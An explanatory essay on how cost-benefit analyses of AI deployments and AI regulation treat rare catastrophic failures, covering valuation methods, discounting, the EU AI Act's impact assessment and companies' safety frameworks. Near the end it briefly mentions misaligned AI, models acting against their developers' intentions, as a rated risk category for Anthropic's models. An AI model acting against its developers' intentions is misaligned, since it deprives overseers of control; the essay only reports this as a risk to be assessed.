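# How Cost-Benefit Analyses of AI Deployments Handle Low-Probability Severe Failures

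## What does a cost-benefit analysis do with a rare disaster?

Cost-benefit analysis tests whether a project, product or regulation does more good than harm by expressing both in money and comparing the totals. Governments use it for roads, pollution limits and safety rules, and the same reasoning now appears in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), such as whether a hospital should let a model read scans or a legislature should make developers run more tests before a release. Most of the effects are ordinary, like hours saved or errors to correct. A few are failures that would be enormously costly but have rarely or never happened. The chance of an outcome far worse than the usual range is called tail risk, and the figure an analyst gives these failures can determine whether the benefits exceed the costs.

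### How the sum works

The analyst lists every effect the project would have, compared with not doing it, and assigns each possible outcome a probability and a monetary value. Multiplying the two for each outcome and adding up the results gives the expected value. For example, a machine with a 1-in-10 chance of breaking down this year and a repair cost of $20,000 has an expected repair cost of $2,000, although the actual cost will be either $0 or $20,000. The analyst then discounts effects in later years, which means counting them at less than their full value, and subtracts total costs from total benefits. The project passes if the result, called the net benefit, is positive.

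Some AI researchers define risk this way. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for monitoring AI systems continuously, defines AI risk as the expected magnitude of harm from a system's behaviour over a set period. By that measure, a system that causes $10 million of minor damage every year is as risky as one with a 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of causing $100 billion of damage. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it.

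### Putting a price on the risk of death

Many of the worst harms are deaths, which have no market price. Economists value them using the value of a statistical life: the money people give up for small reductions in the risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) gives the arithmetic. A woman who would pay $1,000 to cut her yearly risk of dying by 1 in 10,000 has a value of a statistical life of $10 million, because 10,000 people like her would together pay $10 million to save, on average, one of them. This does not mean that any of them would agree to die for $10 million. The EPA, the US environmental regulator, likewise stresses that it prices small reductions in risk and puts no dollar value on individual lives.

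Estimates of the value of a statistical life come mainly from wages. Dangerous jobs tend to pay more than comparable safe ones, and economists use statistical methods to estimate how much of the difference compensates for danger. Other studies look at what buyers pay for safer cars or smoke detectors, or ask people directly what they would pay. All these methods have flaws. Workers may misjudge the dangers they face, and the sums people name in surveys often fail to rise in proportion to the risk. In 2013 the US Department of Transportation averaged nine wage studies and got $9.1 million in 2012 dollars. It had excluded several others, including two whose results, about $22 million and $36 million, it considered implausibly high. The department's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which it keeps up to date, now gives $14.2 million for analyses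 with a base year of 2025, after adjustments for prices and incomes.

The department applies the same value to every kind of risk, so 7,000 people who die in a single afternoon count the same as 7,000 who die separately over a year. The method also works only for small risks. At the same rate, the woman above would have to pay $1 million to remove a 1-in-10 risk of dying, which she probably could not afford. The department accepts that a constant value no longer holds once the payment takes a large share of a person's income.

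### Harms that come later

A harm next year counts for less than the same harm today. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting*, part of the UK finance ministry's manual for judging public spending, gives two reasons. People prefer good things sooner, and they expect to be richer later, when an extra pound will matter less to them. The calculation is compound interest in reverse. An example in *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, from OIRA, the White House office that reviews federal regulations, discounts a $200 million cost at 7% a year, to $187 million if it falls one year later, $175 million after two and $163 million after three.

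Discounting has a large effect over decades. A $100 billion disaster fifty years away has a present value of about $37 billion at a discount rate of 2% and $3.4 billion at 7%. At a hundred years, the 7% figure is about $115 million. The choice of rate alone can therefore determine whether a policy's benefits exceed its costs. In CETEx's *How should the UK government be changing its approach to discounting*, a policy with mostly distant benefits returns £1.17 per pound of cost at 1.4%, 44 pence at the standard UK rate of 3.5%, and 18 pence at 5%.

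Official discount rates also change. The 2003 US guidance told agencies to use both 3% and 7%. A 2023 revision replaced these with lower rates, and the White House budget office restored the 2003 version in 2025. In Britain, HM Treasury lowers its rate to 3.0% after thirty years and 2.5% after seventy-five, and does not count effects beyond 125 years.

According to HM Treasury's *Findings and Recommendations Green Book Discount Rate Review*, one percentage point of Britain's 3.5% discount rate is an adjustment for catastrophic risk. It gives distant returns less weight because a catastrophe may wipe them out before they arrive. This is sensible for a bridge but awkward for a measure meant to make catastrophes less likely, because the risk of catastrophe then reduces the value placed on the measure's benefits.

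### A $100 billion example

A hypothetical AI system produces $50 million a year in benefits and $5 million a year in everyday harms. It also has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that costs $100 billion. (At $14.2 million per statistical life, about 7,000 deaths would cost that much without any property damage.) The expected cost of the disaster is $100 billion divided by 10,000, or $10 million a year. Subtracting both costs from the benefits leaves a net benefit of $35 million a year, so the system easily passes the cost-benefit test.

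If the chance is instead 1 in 1,000, the expected cost of the disaster rises to $100 million and the net benefit falls to minus $55 million, even though an ordinary year with the system looks the same as before.

| Yearly chance of disaster | Expected cost of disaster | Net benefit per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $44 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $10 million | $35 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | −$55 million |
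| 1 in 100 | $1 billion | −$955 million |

The system is worth deploying only if the yearly chance of disaster is below about 1 in 2,200, where the expected cost of the disaster equals the $45 million that the system is otherwise worth. Watching the system run does little to show whether the chance is above or below that threshold. A system with a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 will get through ten years without a disaster 99.9% of the time, and one with a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 will do so 99% of the time.

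The result also depends on when the disaster occurs. If this year's use of the system causes a disaster that only surfaces in fifty years, a 7% discount rate cuts the expected cost, at a probability of 1 in 1,000, from $100 million to $3.4 million. The net benefit then rises from minus $55 million to plus $41.6 million.

A tenfold error in the probability would not be unusual. Price recalls that, in the inquiry into the 1986 loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, NASA's managers said they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of 1 in 100,000, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put it at about 1 in 100. AI has no agreed starting estimate. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the mean estimate was a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 if organisations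 and governments carried on as usual. That estimate covers all AI, so it does not translate into odds for one product, but anyone who proposes 1 in 10,000 for a very capable system still needs to justify the figure.

The reversal in the table has a precedent. In his book *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge Richard Posner analysed a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Physicists had considered a scenario in which exotic particles would turn the Earth into a small, hyperdense sphere, though most of them thought it extremely unlikely. According to *The Big One* (Parson, 2007), Posner first put the collider's net benefit at $400 million. He then priced the end of the world at $600 trillion, took a yearly probability of 1 in 10 million, and got an expected cost of about $500 million over ten years of operation. This changed the net benefit to minus $100 million. Parson used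 another published probability, 1 in 500 million, which lowered the expected cost to $10 million and made the net benefit positive again. Posner had also cut the value of a statistical life to $50,000 for risks below one in a million. Parson rejects the cut, and a conventional value would raise the cost of the disaster 40 to 100 times.

Parson doubts that such an exercise makes the decision more rational. He argues that the numbers are so easy to adjust that people are likely to choose them to justify a decision they have already made. This seems right for the collider, partly because the only way to limit the risk was to close the machine or restrict the research. The developer of an AI system usually has intermediate options, such as a smaller release or better safeguards, and a rough calculation can help to compare them even when it cannot settle whether to deploy at all.

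Another weakness of the collider probabilities was that they were upper bounds, which the physicists worked out from facts like the survival of the Moon. Kent (2002), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, points out that an upper bound is consistent with a true risk of zero. An upper bound can also sound more reassuring than it is. One group of physicists put the risk at no more than 2 in 100 million over the collider's lifetime, which still allows for up to 120 expected deaths in a world of six billion people.

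Suppose, though, that a developer does have a proper estimate and an argument to back it. The argument itself may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the true probability of a catastrophe X in terms of whether the argument A is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its own reasoning holds. Suppose that probability is one in a billion, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the reasoning contains a serious flaw, and a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake. Ord and colleagues argue that this extra uncertainty is more likely to raise the estimate than lower it, because when the reported probability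 is already tiny, nearly any other value is higher.

The correction can also reverse the result in the AI example. Suppose the developer reports a probability of 1 in 10,000, but there is a 1% chance that the safety case is flawed and a 10% yearly chance of disaster if it is. The combined probability is then about 1 in 900, and the net benefit is minus $65 million. The 1% and 10% figures are invented, but they do not look extreme for a new technology.

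### Risk, deep uncertainty and events nobody has imagined

Analysts can sometimes estimate the probability of a disaster even when it is very rare. No one alive has seen a large asteroid hit the Earth, but astronomers can estimate how often it happens by studying old impacts on the Earth and the Moon and tracking objects that come close. This evidence gives them a base rate, which is how often an event has happened in a relevant group of past cases. Specialists use "risk" in a narrow sense for cases like this, where they can put numbers on the probabilities with reasonable confidence.

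Asteroids also have a fat tail, meaning that extreme losses are common enough to dominate the average. Parson gives an expected toll of 1,000 to 10,000 deaths a year, nearly all of it from the largest and rarest impacts. An analyst who averaged the last hundred years would get close to zero. (With some fat tails the average never settles down at all, however long the record.)

Correlated failures, which tend to happen together because they share a cause, make averages misleading for a different reason. If a thousand hospitals all use one model, it might fail at all of them on the same day, which would hardly ever happen if each hospital used a different program. The expected loss can be the same in both cases, even though the worst day is far worse with the shared model.

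Under deep uncertainty, analysts cannot agree on probabilities or cannot list the possible outcomes. The economist John Maynard Keynes said, for example, that no one could calculate a probability for the price of copper twenty years ahead. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, imagines a decision-maker who has two models of the same choice, one with an expected harm of $1 billion and the other with $10 billion, and no way to tell which is right. He adds that if two respectable models disagree this much, the truth may well lie outside both.

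Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, calls deep uncertainty incoherent as a guide to policy, since officials have to choose anyway and each choice implies a probability. He has a point, because anyone who deploys the system in the example on grounds of net benefit is assuming that the probability of disaster is below 1 in 2,200. But a probability inferred from a decision shows only what the decision-maker assumed and is no evidence that the assumption is true.

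His argument also works only for disasters that somebody has thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between events that people have observed, events they have only imagined, and events nobody has imagined yet. Analysts can estimate the losses from an imagined event if it is described in enough detail. For example, the US terrorism insurance programme asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb at a named street corner in Atlanta, although no such attack has ever happened. Analysts leave out events nobody has imagined, which has the same effect on the total as giving them a probability of zero.

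The methods that engineers developed for nuclear plants and aircraft depend on specifying in advance the ways a system might fail. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) argue that this is not possible for the most capable general-purpose AI models, and they report no consensus on the best available method.

### Who does the sum, and for what

Regulators make comparisons of this kind for AI to judge whether a rule would leave society better off. Companies and public agencies use them to decide whether to deploy a particular system, and insurers use them to work out what premium would cover the claims they might have to pay.

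The expected loss can vary widely depending on whose losses the analysis counts. If a $100 billion disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, it costs society an expected $100 million a year. A developer with $1 billion in assets cannot lose more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1 million a year, and deployment looks profitable. An insurer whose policy caps the payout at $50 million has an expected payout of $50,000 a year for this event.

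Most published examples analyze rules, and US agencies have to prepare such analyses for large regulations. These analyses reverse the costs and benefits of a deployment analysis. *Could regulatory cost-benefit analysis stop frontier AI* explains that the AI benefits a rule would sacrifice count as its costs, and the AI harms it would prevent count as its benefits. If the example system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, banning it would cost $50 million a year and prevent $15 million of expected harm, for a net benefit of minus $35 million.

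The net benefit of a ban is the net benefit of deployment with the sign reversed, but most rules are milder than a ban. Suppose a rule requires safeguards that cost $20 million a year and halve the chance of disaster. If that chance is 1 in 10,000 without the safeguards, they prevent $5 million of expected harm, and the rule costs more than it saves. If the chance is 1 in 1,000, they prevent $50 million, and the rule has a net benefit of $30 million. In this second case, however, the system still has a net cost of $25 million even with the safeguards. A favourable analysis of a rule therefore does not show that the deployments that comply with it are worthwhile.

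An analyst can include a rare disaster in a standard cost-benefit analysis. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that doing so already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, including those caused by AI. In practice, analysts have often left them out. Phillips-Robins noted in 2022 that no public regulatory analysis had tried to calculate the value of regulating misaligned or hostile general AI. This omission favours deployment, whether the analyst is assessing an AI system or a rule to make it safer. Without the disaster, the example system shows a net benefit of $45 million a year, and the safety rule shows a loss of $20 million.

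## How do regulators count severe failures when they assess AI rules?

When a US agency assesses a large rule, it follows Circular A-4, a manual on regulatory analysis issued in 2003 by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Most of the manual is written for cases where analysts can estimate probabilities. One short passage, which Farber quotes in his critique, deals with cases where they cannot. The agency may present several plausible scenarios without saying how likely each one is, and add any information that might help readers judge which is most likely. If the uncertainty matters to the conclusion about net benefits, the agency should consider doing more research before it makes the rule, especially where the decision is irreversible or needs a large upfront investment.

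The rule from the previous section requires $20 million of safeguards a year and halves the chance of a $100 billion disaster. An agency following this passage could show that the rule has a net cost of $15 million a year if the annual chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000, and a net benefit of $30 million a year if it is 1 in 1,000. The agency would then discuss in words which probability is more plausible.

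Farber objects that the circular gives no advice on how to build the scenarios or what to do with the results. In this example, an agency following the guidance could pick 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 as its scenarios and find that the rule's costs exceed its benefits in both, or pick 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 and find that the benefits exceed the costs in both.

Farber would point agencies to formal decision rules that don't require a single probability, because the scenarios are too far outside anyone's experience to leave the choice to officials' intuition. He would borrow language for the general framework from the federal guidelines on environmental impact statements, which many agencies and courts already know. Phillips-Robins would rather have agencies estimate the probabilities anyway. He would also make them justify the decision in words, since a total that depends on a tiny probability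 of an enormous loss is a weak basis for policy. He worries about letting agencies take risky actions without considering a catastrophe, and about demanding implausibly definite evidence from an agency that wants to prevent one.

The 2023 revision of the circular lowered the discount rates and let agencies account for risk aversion, which means treating a gamble as worse than its expected value. On 31 January 2025 an executive order directed OMB to return to the 2003 text, including the passage Farber had criticised. The same order set a budget for the costs of new rules, and the harm a rule prevents does not count towards it.

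### Rules that nobody proposes

Better guidance might not help much if, as Livermore (2022) argues in *Catastrophic Risk Review*, the main obstacles are institutional. The White House reviewers at OIRA see a rule only after an agency has decided to write one. Agencies choose their projects under pressure from Congress, the courts, the White House and interest groups, and cost-benefit analysis has no formal part in that choice. The reviewers can therefore stop or improve a bad rule, but they do not examine why an agency has written no rule. Livermore thinks inaction is much more likely than action to make a catastrophe worse, so cost-benefit analysis misses the most important decisions.

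Livermore argues that agencies are sometimes too strict and sometimes too passive, depending on their politics, and he calls the picture of the overactive agency a caricature. If agencies did tend to regulate everything they could, OIRA would only have to block the rules that cost more than they were worth. He proposes that OIRA also lead a regular review of catastrophic risks and look for measures whose benefits exceed their costs. OIRA did something similar under President George W. Bush, when it sent agencies "prompt letters" urging them to take up worthwhile measures they had neglected. Livermore adds that OIRA is already short of money and would need more staff for the job.

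He also believes that some affordable measures already available to governments against catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI, would pass a cost-benefit test with today's methods. This claim is hard to check for AI because, as of 2022, no public analysis had attempted the calculation.

### The European Union prices the costs

The European Union did put AI on its agenda, so its experience is a partial test of Livermore's diagnosis. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or controls a safety function in a machine. Before proposing the act, the European Commission had to assess its likely effects.

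The headline figure in the European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) is the cost of complying with the Act, between €100 million and €500 million in total for businesses and public authorities by 2025. The Commission's full *Impact Assessment* (2021) shows the calculation. The Commission assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop. Meeting the requirements on data, documentation and information for users would add up to €10,780, but the Commission lowered this to between €6,000 and €7,000 because companies would do some of the work anyway. It treated this reduced cost as 4% to 5% of the development cost and applied that share to a high forecast of AI investment in the EU, €65 billion in 2025. This gave about €3 billion if the rules covered every AI system.

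The last step was to guess how many systems the rules would cover. The Commission said it could not estimate the cost precisely because legislators had not yet decided which systems would count as high-risk. It assumed that no more than 5% to 15% of systems would. That share of €3 billion is €150 million to €450 million, which the Commission reported as "€100 million to €500 million". Checks by outside assessors would add about €100 million more.

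The benefits have no such calculation. The European Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021) reproduces a table of them from the draft assessment:

| Benefit | Who gains | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights | Citizens | Not quantifiable |
| Higher trust and legal certainty in AI | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
| Higher uptake | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
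| More beneficial applications | Citizens | Not quantifiable |

A note under the table defines the two labels. "Not quantifiable" means impossible to calculate, as with the economic value of avoiding violations of fundamental rights. "Not directly quantifiable" means the calculation is possible in theory, but would require much more data or a large number of assumptions.

The distinction is reasonable, but the first row is in the wrong category. It combines safety with fundamental rights, which pose different problems. Governments routinely put money values on small risks of death, as the US Department of Transportation does with its $14.2 million figure. For safety, the Commission lacked an estimate of how many deaths and injuries the Act would prevent. That is a shortage of data and belongs under "not directly quantifiable". Putting a price on a right is harder, although regulators have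 tried, as California's did for its privacy rules.

The Commission could also have made assumptions about safety, as it did about costs. Its cost estimate relied on assumptions about the average system, future investment, the share of work that companies would do anyway and the share of systems that would be high-risk. A similar estimate for injuries would have started from weaker evidence, because AI systems had caused few recorded accidents by 2021, while the consultants who worked on the costs had standard tables of working hours and wages. Still, legislators would have learned more from a wide range with stated assumptions than from no estimate.

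The assessment discusses severe failures only qualitatively. The Commission wrote that the Act should reduce the risks of death, injury and property damage, and it mentioned software that runs critical utilities as a case where the consequences for safety could be severe. It did not estimate how often such software might fail or how much harm would follow. Severity mattered mainly in choosing which systems to regulate, because the Commission defined high risk by combining how likely a violation was with how bad it would be. The possibility of a rare disaster could therefore bring a system under the rules without adding to the estimated benefits of regulating it.

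The Commission compared its policy options by giving them plus signs, from one for "partially better" than doing nothing to three for "much better". One of its criteria was the ratio of costs to benefits, which it could not calculate. It still concluded that rules for high-risk systems alone would be cost-effective and that the same rules for all AI would not. It expected the broader rules to make people safer but did not estimate the value of the extra safety. It put their compliance cost at about €3 billion and said it rejected them because the extra cost would bring little extra trust, as most of the additional systems did not depend on trust.

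### What the reviewers asked for

The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, rejected the first draft in December 2020. It named three main shortcomings. The draft did not explain how the Act would fit with other AI initiatives, especially a planned liability law. It did not spell out what the policy options contained or present a complete set of them. It also did not clearly show how large the costs would be for the regulated systems, or whether they would keep small companies out of the market.

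Some of the Board's detailed comments concerned the risks. It asked how officials could reliably identify high-risk systems when AI is complex, unpredictable and constantly changing. It also asked for a firm justification for the Act's proposed ban on four practices, and for indicators of whether the law had succeeded. But it did not ask for an estimate of the harm the Act would prevent.

The Board approved the second draft in March 2021 with one remaining complaint, again about costs. The Commission had not justified its figures or given their sources, and the Board asked it to explain where and why they differed from the consultants' figures. The benefits table attached to the approval had no amount in any row. This counts against Livermore's view that institutions are the main problem, because the severe harms still had no number even though a regulator had taken the initiative and an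 internal reviewer had sent the analysis back once.

The public argument that followed was also about costs. In July 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, estimated that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. CEPS, the Brussels think tank that had led the consultants' study, replied that the Center had misread its work.

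In the impact assessment, the costs of human oversight, of making a system robust and accurate, and of the other requirements add up to €29,277 per system, or 17% of €170,000. The higher of two forecasts for AI investment in the EU totals €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, and 17% of that is €31 billion. CEPS objected that the 17% applied only to companies that did none of the required work already, and that most AI systems would not be high-risk. If one system in ten is high-risk, counting only those systems reduces the €31 billion to €3.1 billion.

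CEPS had the stronger argument, because the Center's total includes systems that the Act barely regulates. Still, the two sides shared a set of figures, so they could check each other's work and trace a tenfold gap to particular assumptions, which nobody could do for the harms.

### A British attempt at the benefits

The UK government commissioned a similar study before deciding how to regulate AI. Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023) compares a central AI regulator with changes to the rules of existing regulators. The consultants modelled how each option would affect the AI market, including the cost of compliance and the revenue lost when a regulator bans a product. Bans had by far the largest effect on the market. They were also the main tool for preventing harm, but the consultants could not quantify the harm prevented.

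Frontier Economics went further than the Commission and offered an illustration. An earlier study had put the yearly cost of workplace discrimination in the UK at £127 billion. If AI were responsible for 1% of that, and regulation cut the probability of a discriminatory outcome by 10%, the benefit would be £127 million, which Frontier Economics rounded to about £100 million. Both percentages were hypothetical, but readers can substitute their own. If AI caused 0.1% of the discrimination, for example, the benefit would be £12.7 million.

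The consultants compared the two options on discrimination, social manipulation and online harm. Most of these harms happen often, and national surveys can be used to roughly estimate their total cost. The same approach would not work for a failure that has never occurred, because there is no yearly total from which to take 1%. Frontier Economics also warned that readers might look only at the numbers and conclude that regulating AI has costs but no benefits. It advised reading the figures together with the discussion of harms, but an official who needs a single total will find that advice hard to follow.

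### Europe delays the rules

The EU postponed the AI Act's main requirements for high-risk systems shortly before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. It did so mainly because the harmonised standards, which are technical specifications a company can follow to show that it complies, were late. According to the law firm Cooley, stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement, now have until 2 December 2027, and AI used as a safety component in products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

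The Commission did not prepare a separate impact assessment for the change. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the Commission considered the amendments "technical in nature". The Commission's own guidelines call for an assessment when a proposal is likely to have a major impact, or when there is a choice between policy options. Consumer and human rights groups objected to the delay, while industry groups generally supported it and some wanted a longer one.

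The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) estimates that waiting for the standards would save €68 million to €204 million a year. The calculation starts from the 2021 figures of €100 million to €500 million for compliance and €100 million for verification. In a survey of companies that had signed up to an EU programme for early compliance, 20% expected costs to rise by more than 80% if the standards were not ready, 13% expected a rise of 50% to 80%, and 27% expected a rise of 20% to 50%. The rest gave no figure. The Commission derived an average increase of 34% from these answers and applied it to the 2021 figures to estimate the savings.

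That average seems to count the companies that gave no figure as expecting no increase, since using 80%, 65% and 35% for the three groups and zero for everyone else gives exactly 34%. Leaving those companies out would raise the average to about 57% and the savings to between €113 million and €340 million a year. But companies that would benefit from a delay have a reason to overstate their costs.

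The savings calculation leaves out harm that the requirements might have prevented had they applied sooner. The Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, criticised the savings estimates for the wider package of digital reforms as too simple and one-sided. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change, legislators wrote that companies needed further help with compliance "without reducing the level of protection" that the AI Act seeks to achieve. Until the requirements apply, people affected by a high-risk system lack the protection the Act would have given them, though the level of protection may be unchanged after that.

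It is uncertain how much protection the delay removes. Without standards, many companies would not have known how to comply, and several countries had not yet set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The rules might therefore have prevented much less harm in their first sixteen months than in a normal year under the Act. The Commission could have made this argument with a rough estimate of the harm at stake. The delay resembles the inaction that worries Livermore because it was a decision not to regulate for a while, and it passed without a full assessment.

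### Working backwards from the cost

When regulators cannot measure a benefit, they can use break-even analysis to work out how large it would have to be to cover a rule's costs. Circular A-4 recommends this method, which it also calls "threshold analysis", when unquantified benefits are likely to be important. The US Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism, where the probability of an attack is just as hard to estimate.

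Suppose a rule costs €500 million and regulators value a statistical life at €5 million. The rule breaks even if it prevents 100 deaths. It also breaks even if it prevents no ordinary deaths but cuts the chance of a €10 billion disaster by five percentage points, since 5% of €10 billion is €500 million. Preventing 40 deaths (€200 million) and cutting the chance of the disaster by three percentage points (€300 million) would also be enough.

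The required reduction depends heavily on the size of the disaster:

| Cost of the disaster | Reduction in its probability that pays for a €500 million rule |
|---|---|
| €1 billion | 50 percentage points |
| €10 billion | 5 percentage points |
| €100 billion | 0.5 percentage points |
| €1 trillion | 0.05 percentage points |

A rule cannot remove more risk than exists without it. A rule that halves the chance of a €10 billion disaster justifies a €500 million cost only if that chance would otherwise be at least 10%. If the rule removes only a tenth of the risk, the chance has to be at least 50%. Someone who puts the chance at 1% can therefore conclude that preventing the disaster does not justify the cost, even if the rule eliminates the risk. If the €500 million is a yearly cost, the reduction has to be in the yearly chance.

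The method would have improved the Commission's assessment of the AI Act. At the top of the Commission's range, compliance and verification for high-risk systems cost about €600 million a year. The Act would justify that cost by preventing 120 deaths a year, or one for every 3.7 million people in the EU, and fewer if it also prevented injuries and violations of rights. Rules for all AI would cost €4 billion to €6 billion including verification, which is at least €3.4 billion more. To justify the extra cost, the broader rules would have to prevent at least 680 more deaths a year, or equivalent other harm, from systems that the Commission considered low-risk. That seems unlikely, which is a better reason to reject the broader rules than their small effect on trust.

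The delay saves €68 million to €204 million a year, or about €91 million to €272 million over sixteen months. At €5 million per statistical life, these savings outweigh the harm only if the delay leads to fewer than 18 deaths at the low end or 54 at the high end, again counting other harms as their equivalent in deaths. If the harm is a €10 billion disaster, the savings outweigh it only if the delay raises the chance of that disaster by less than 0.9 percentage points at the low end or 2.7 at the high end. These figures are rough, partly because the deadline for AI in products moved by only twelve months, but an official can still use them to ask hospitals, employers and the police whether harm on that scale is plausible.

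Break-even analysis can settle easy cases even when experts disagree about the exact probability. A rule fails if its break-even threshold is far above any risk reduction experts consider possible, and passes if the threshold is far below what they expect. For example, a €500 million rule against a €100 billion disaster breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.5 percentage points, so a person who expects a cut of one point and another who expects two can agree to adopt it.

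A break-even threshold cannot settle a case in which experts' estimates fall on both sides of it, which is likely for severe AI failures. The choice of scenario also greatly affects the result. Describing the disaster as costing €1 trillion instead of €10 billion makes the required reduction in probability a hundred times smaller, without any new evidence that the disaster could happen or that the rule would prevent it. Almost any safety rule can pass if the imagined disaster is large enough, so an agency that publishes a threshold should say why it chose that disaster and what evidence suggests that the rule will reach the threshold.

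## How do companies and agencies justify deploying AI that could cause severe harm?

Regulators can usually estimate at least what a rule costs to follow, but AI companies rarely quantify either the costs or the benefits when they explain why they released a model. The largest ones rely on safety frameworks, which are company policies that list the dangerous abilities to look for in a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) and the safeguards to add if testers find them.

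### Thresholds for what a model can do

Anthropic comes closest to promising a cost-benefit analysis. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to explain every three to six months, in a public Risk Report, whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their catastrophic risks. The policy describes those risks as the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, but sets no number of deaths or dollars. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers severe harm without specifying an amount. None of the three companies states how unlikely such harm must be before it may release a model.

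| Company | What it has to show | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefits justify the risks | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
| OpenAI | Safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | The safety case for the model is adequate | Internal governance bodies |

Each framework uses capability thresholds to determine which safeguards a model needs. Anthropic has a threshold for models that could significantly help a person with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon. Models that cross it require filters on dangerous requests, vetting for users who need an exemption, and tighter security. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements if a rival lab* (2025), a news story, quotes OpenAI's two levels. A "High" model could amplify existing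 routes to severe harm and needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model could open unprecedented new routes to severe harm and also needs safeguards during development.

Thresholds are practical because a company can test what a model can do before anyone is hurt. But they leave out most of what an expected-value calculation needs. Two equally capable models fall on the same side of a threshold even if one has a thousand vetted users and the other has a billion. The calculation also depends on the strength of the safeguards, since a filter that misses 1% of dangerous requests lets through a hundred times as many as one that misses 0.01%. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of OpenAI's policy, found it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" against misuse.

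### Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview but chose not to put it on general sale. The model could find and exploit "zero-day" flaws, which a program's makers do not yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its tests of the model, traces both the main benefit and the main harm to this ability, because defenders could use it to find and repair flaws and attackers could use it to break in. Anthropic therefore gave organisations that maintain important software access for defensive work only, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

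Anthropic states in a footnote that its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, did not require this decision. The policy covers known and new chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI (models acting against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but it has no threshold for cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's later reporting, Zvi Mowshowitz calls this omission odd, though he understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough on their own.

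The system card rates the dangers the policy does cover in words. It rates the risk from known weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from misaligned behaviour as very low but higher than for earlier models. Anthropic acknowledged that these were judgement calls, partly because the model had reached the top of many of the objectively scored tests.

The benefits of the restricted release are easier to check. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, reported that the model had already found thousands of high-severity flaws and that the restriction would give the software industry time to prepare. But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it, so an estimate of the benefit should count repairs.

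Anthropic released the next model of this class on 9 June in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that detect requests about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology, and in Anthropic's apps a weaker model answers those requests instead. Claude Mythos 5 is the same model without the relevant filters, for vetted partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair gives many figures that measure ability. In one exercise, six biologists each worked with an AI specialist for 16 hours to design a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two of the three pairs with a general biologist beat all three pairs with a plant-disease specialist. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

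Based on evidence like this, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from new chemical or biological weapons to be low but higher than for any previous model, with significant uncertainty. It also thought a determined, well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the unfiltered model, for instance by stealing it. To calculate an expected loss, an analyst would still need to know how many groups might try to build such a weapon, how much the model would improve their odds, and how many people an attack would kill.

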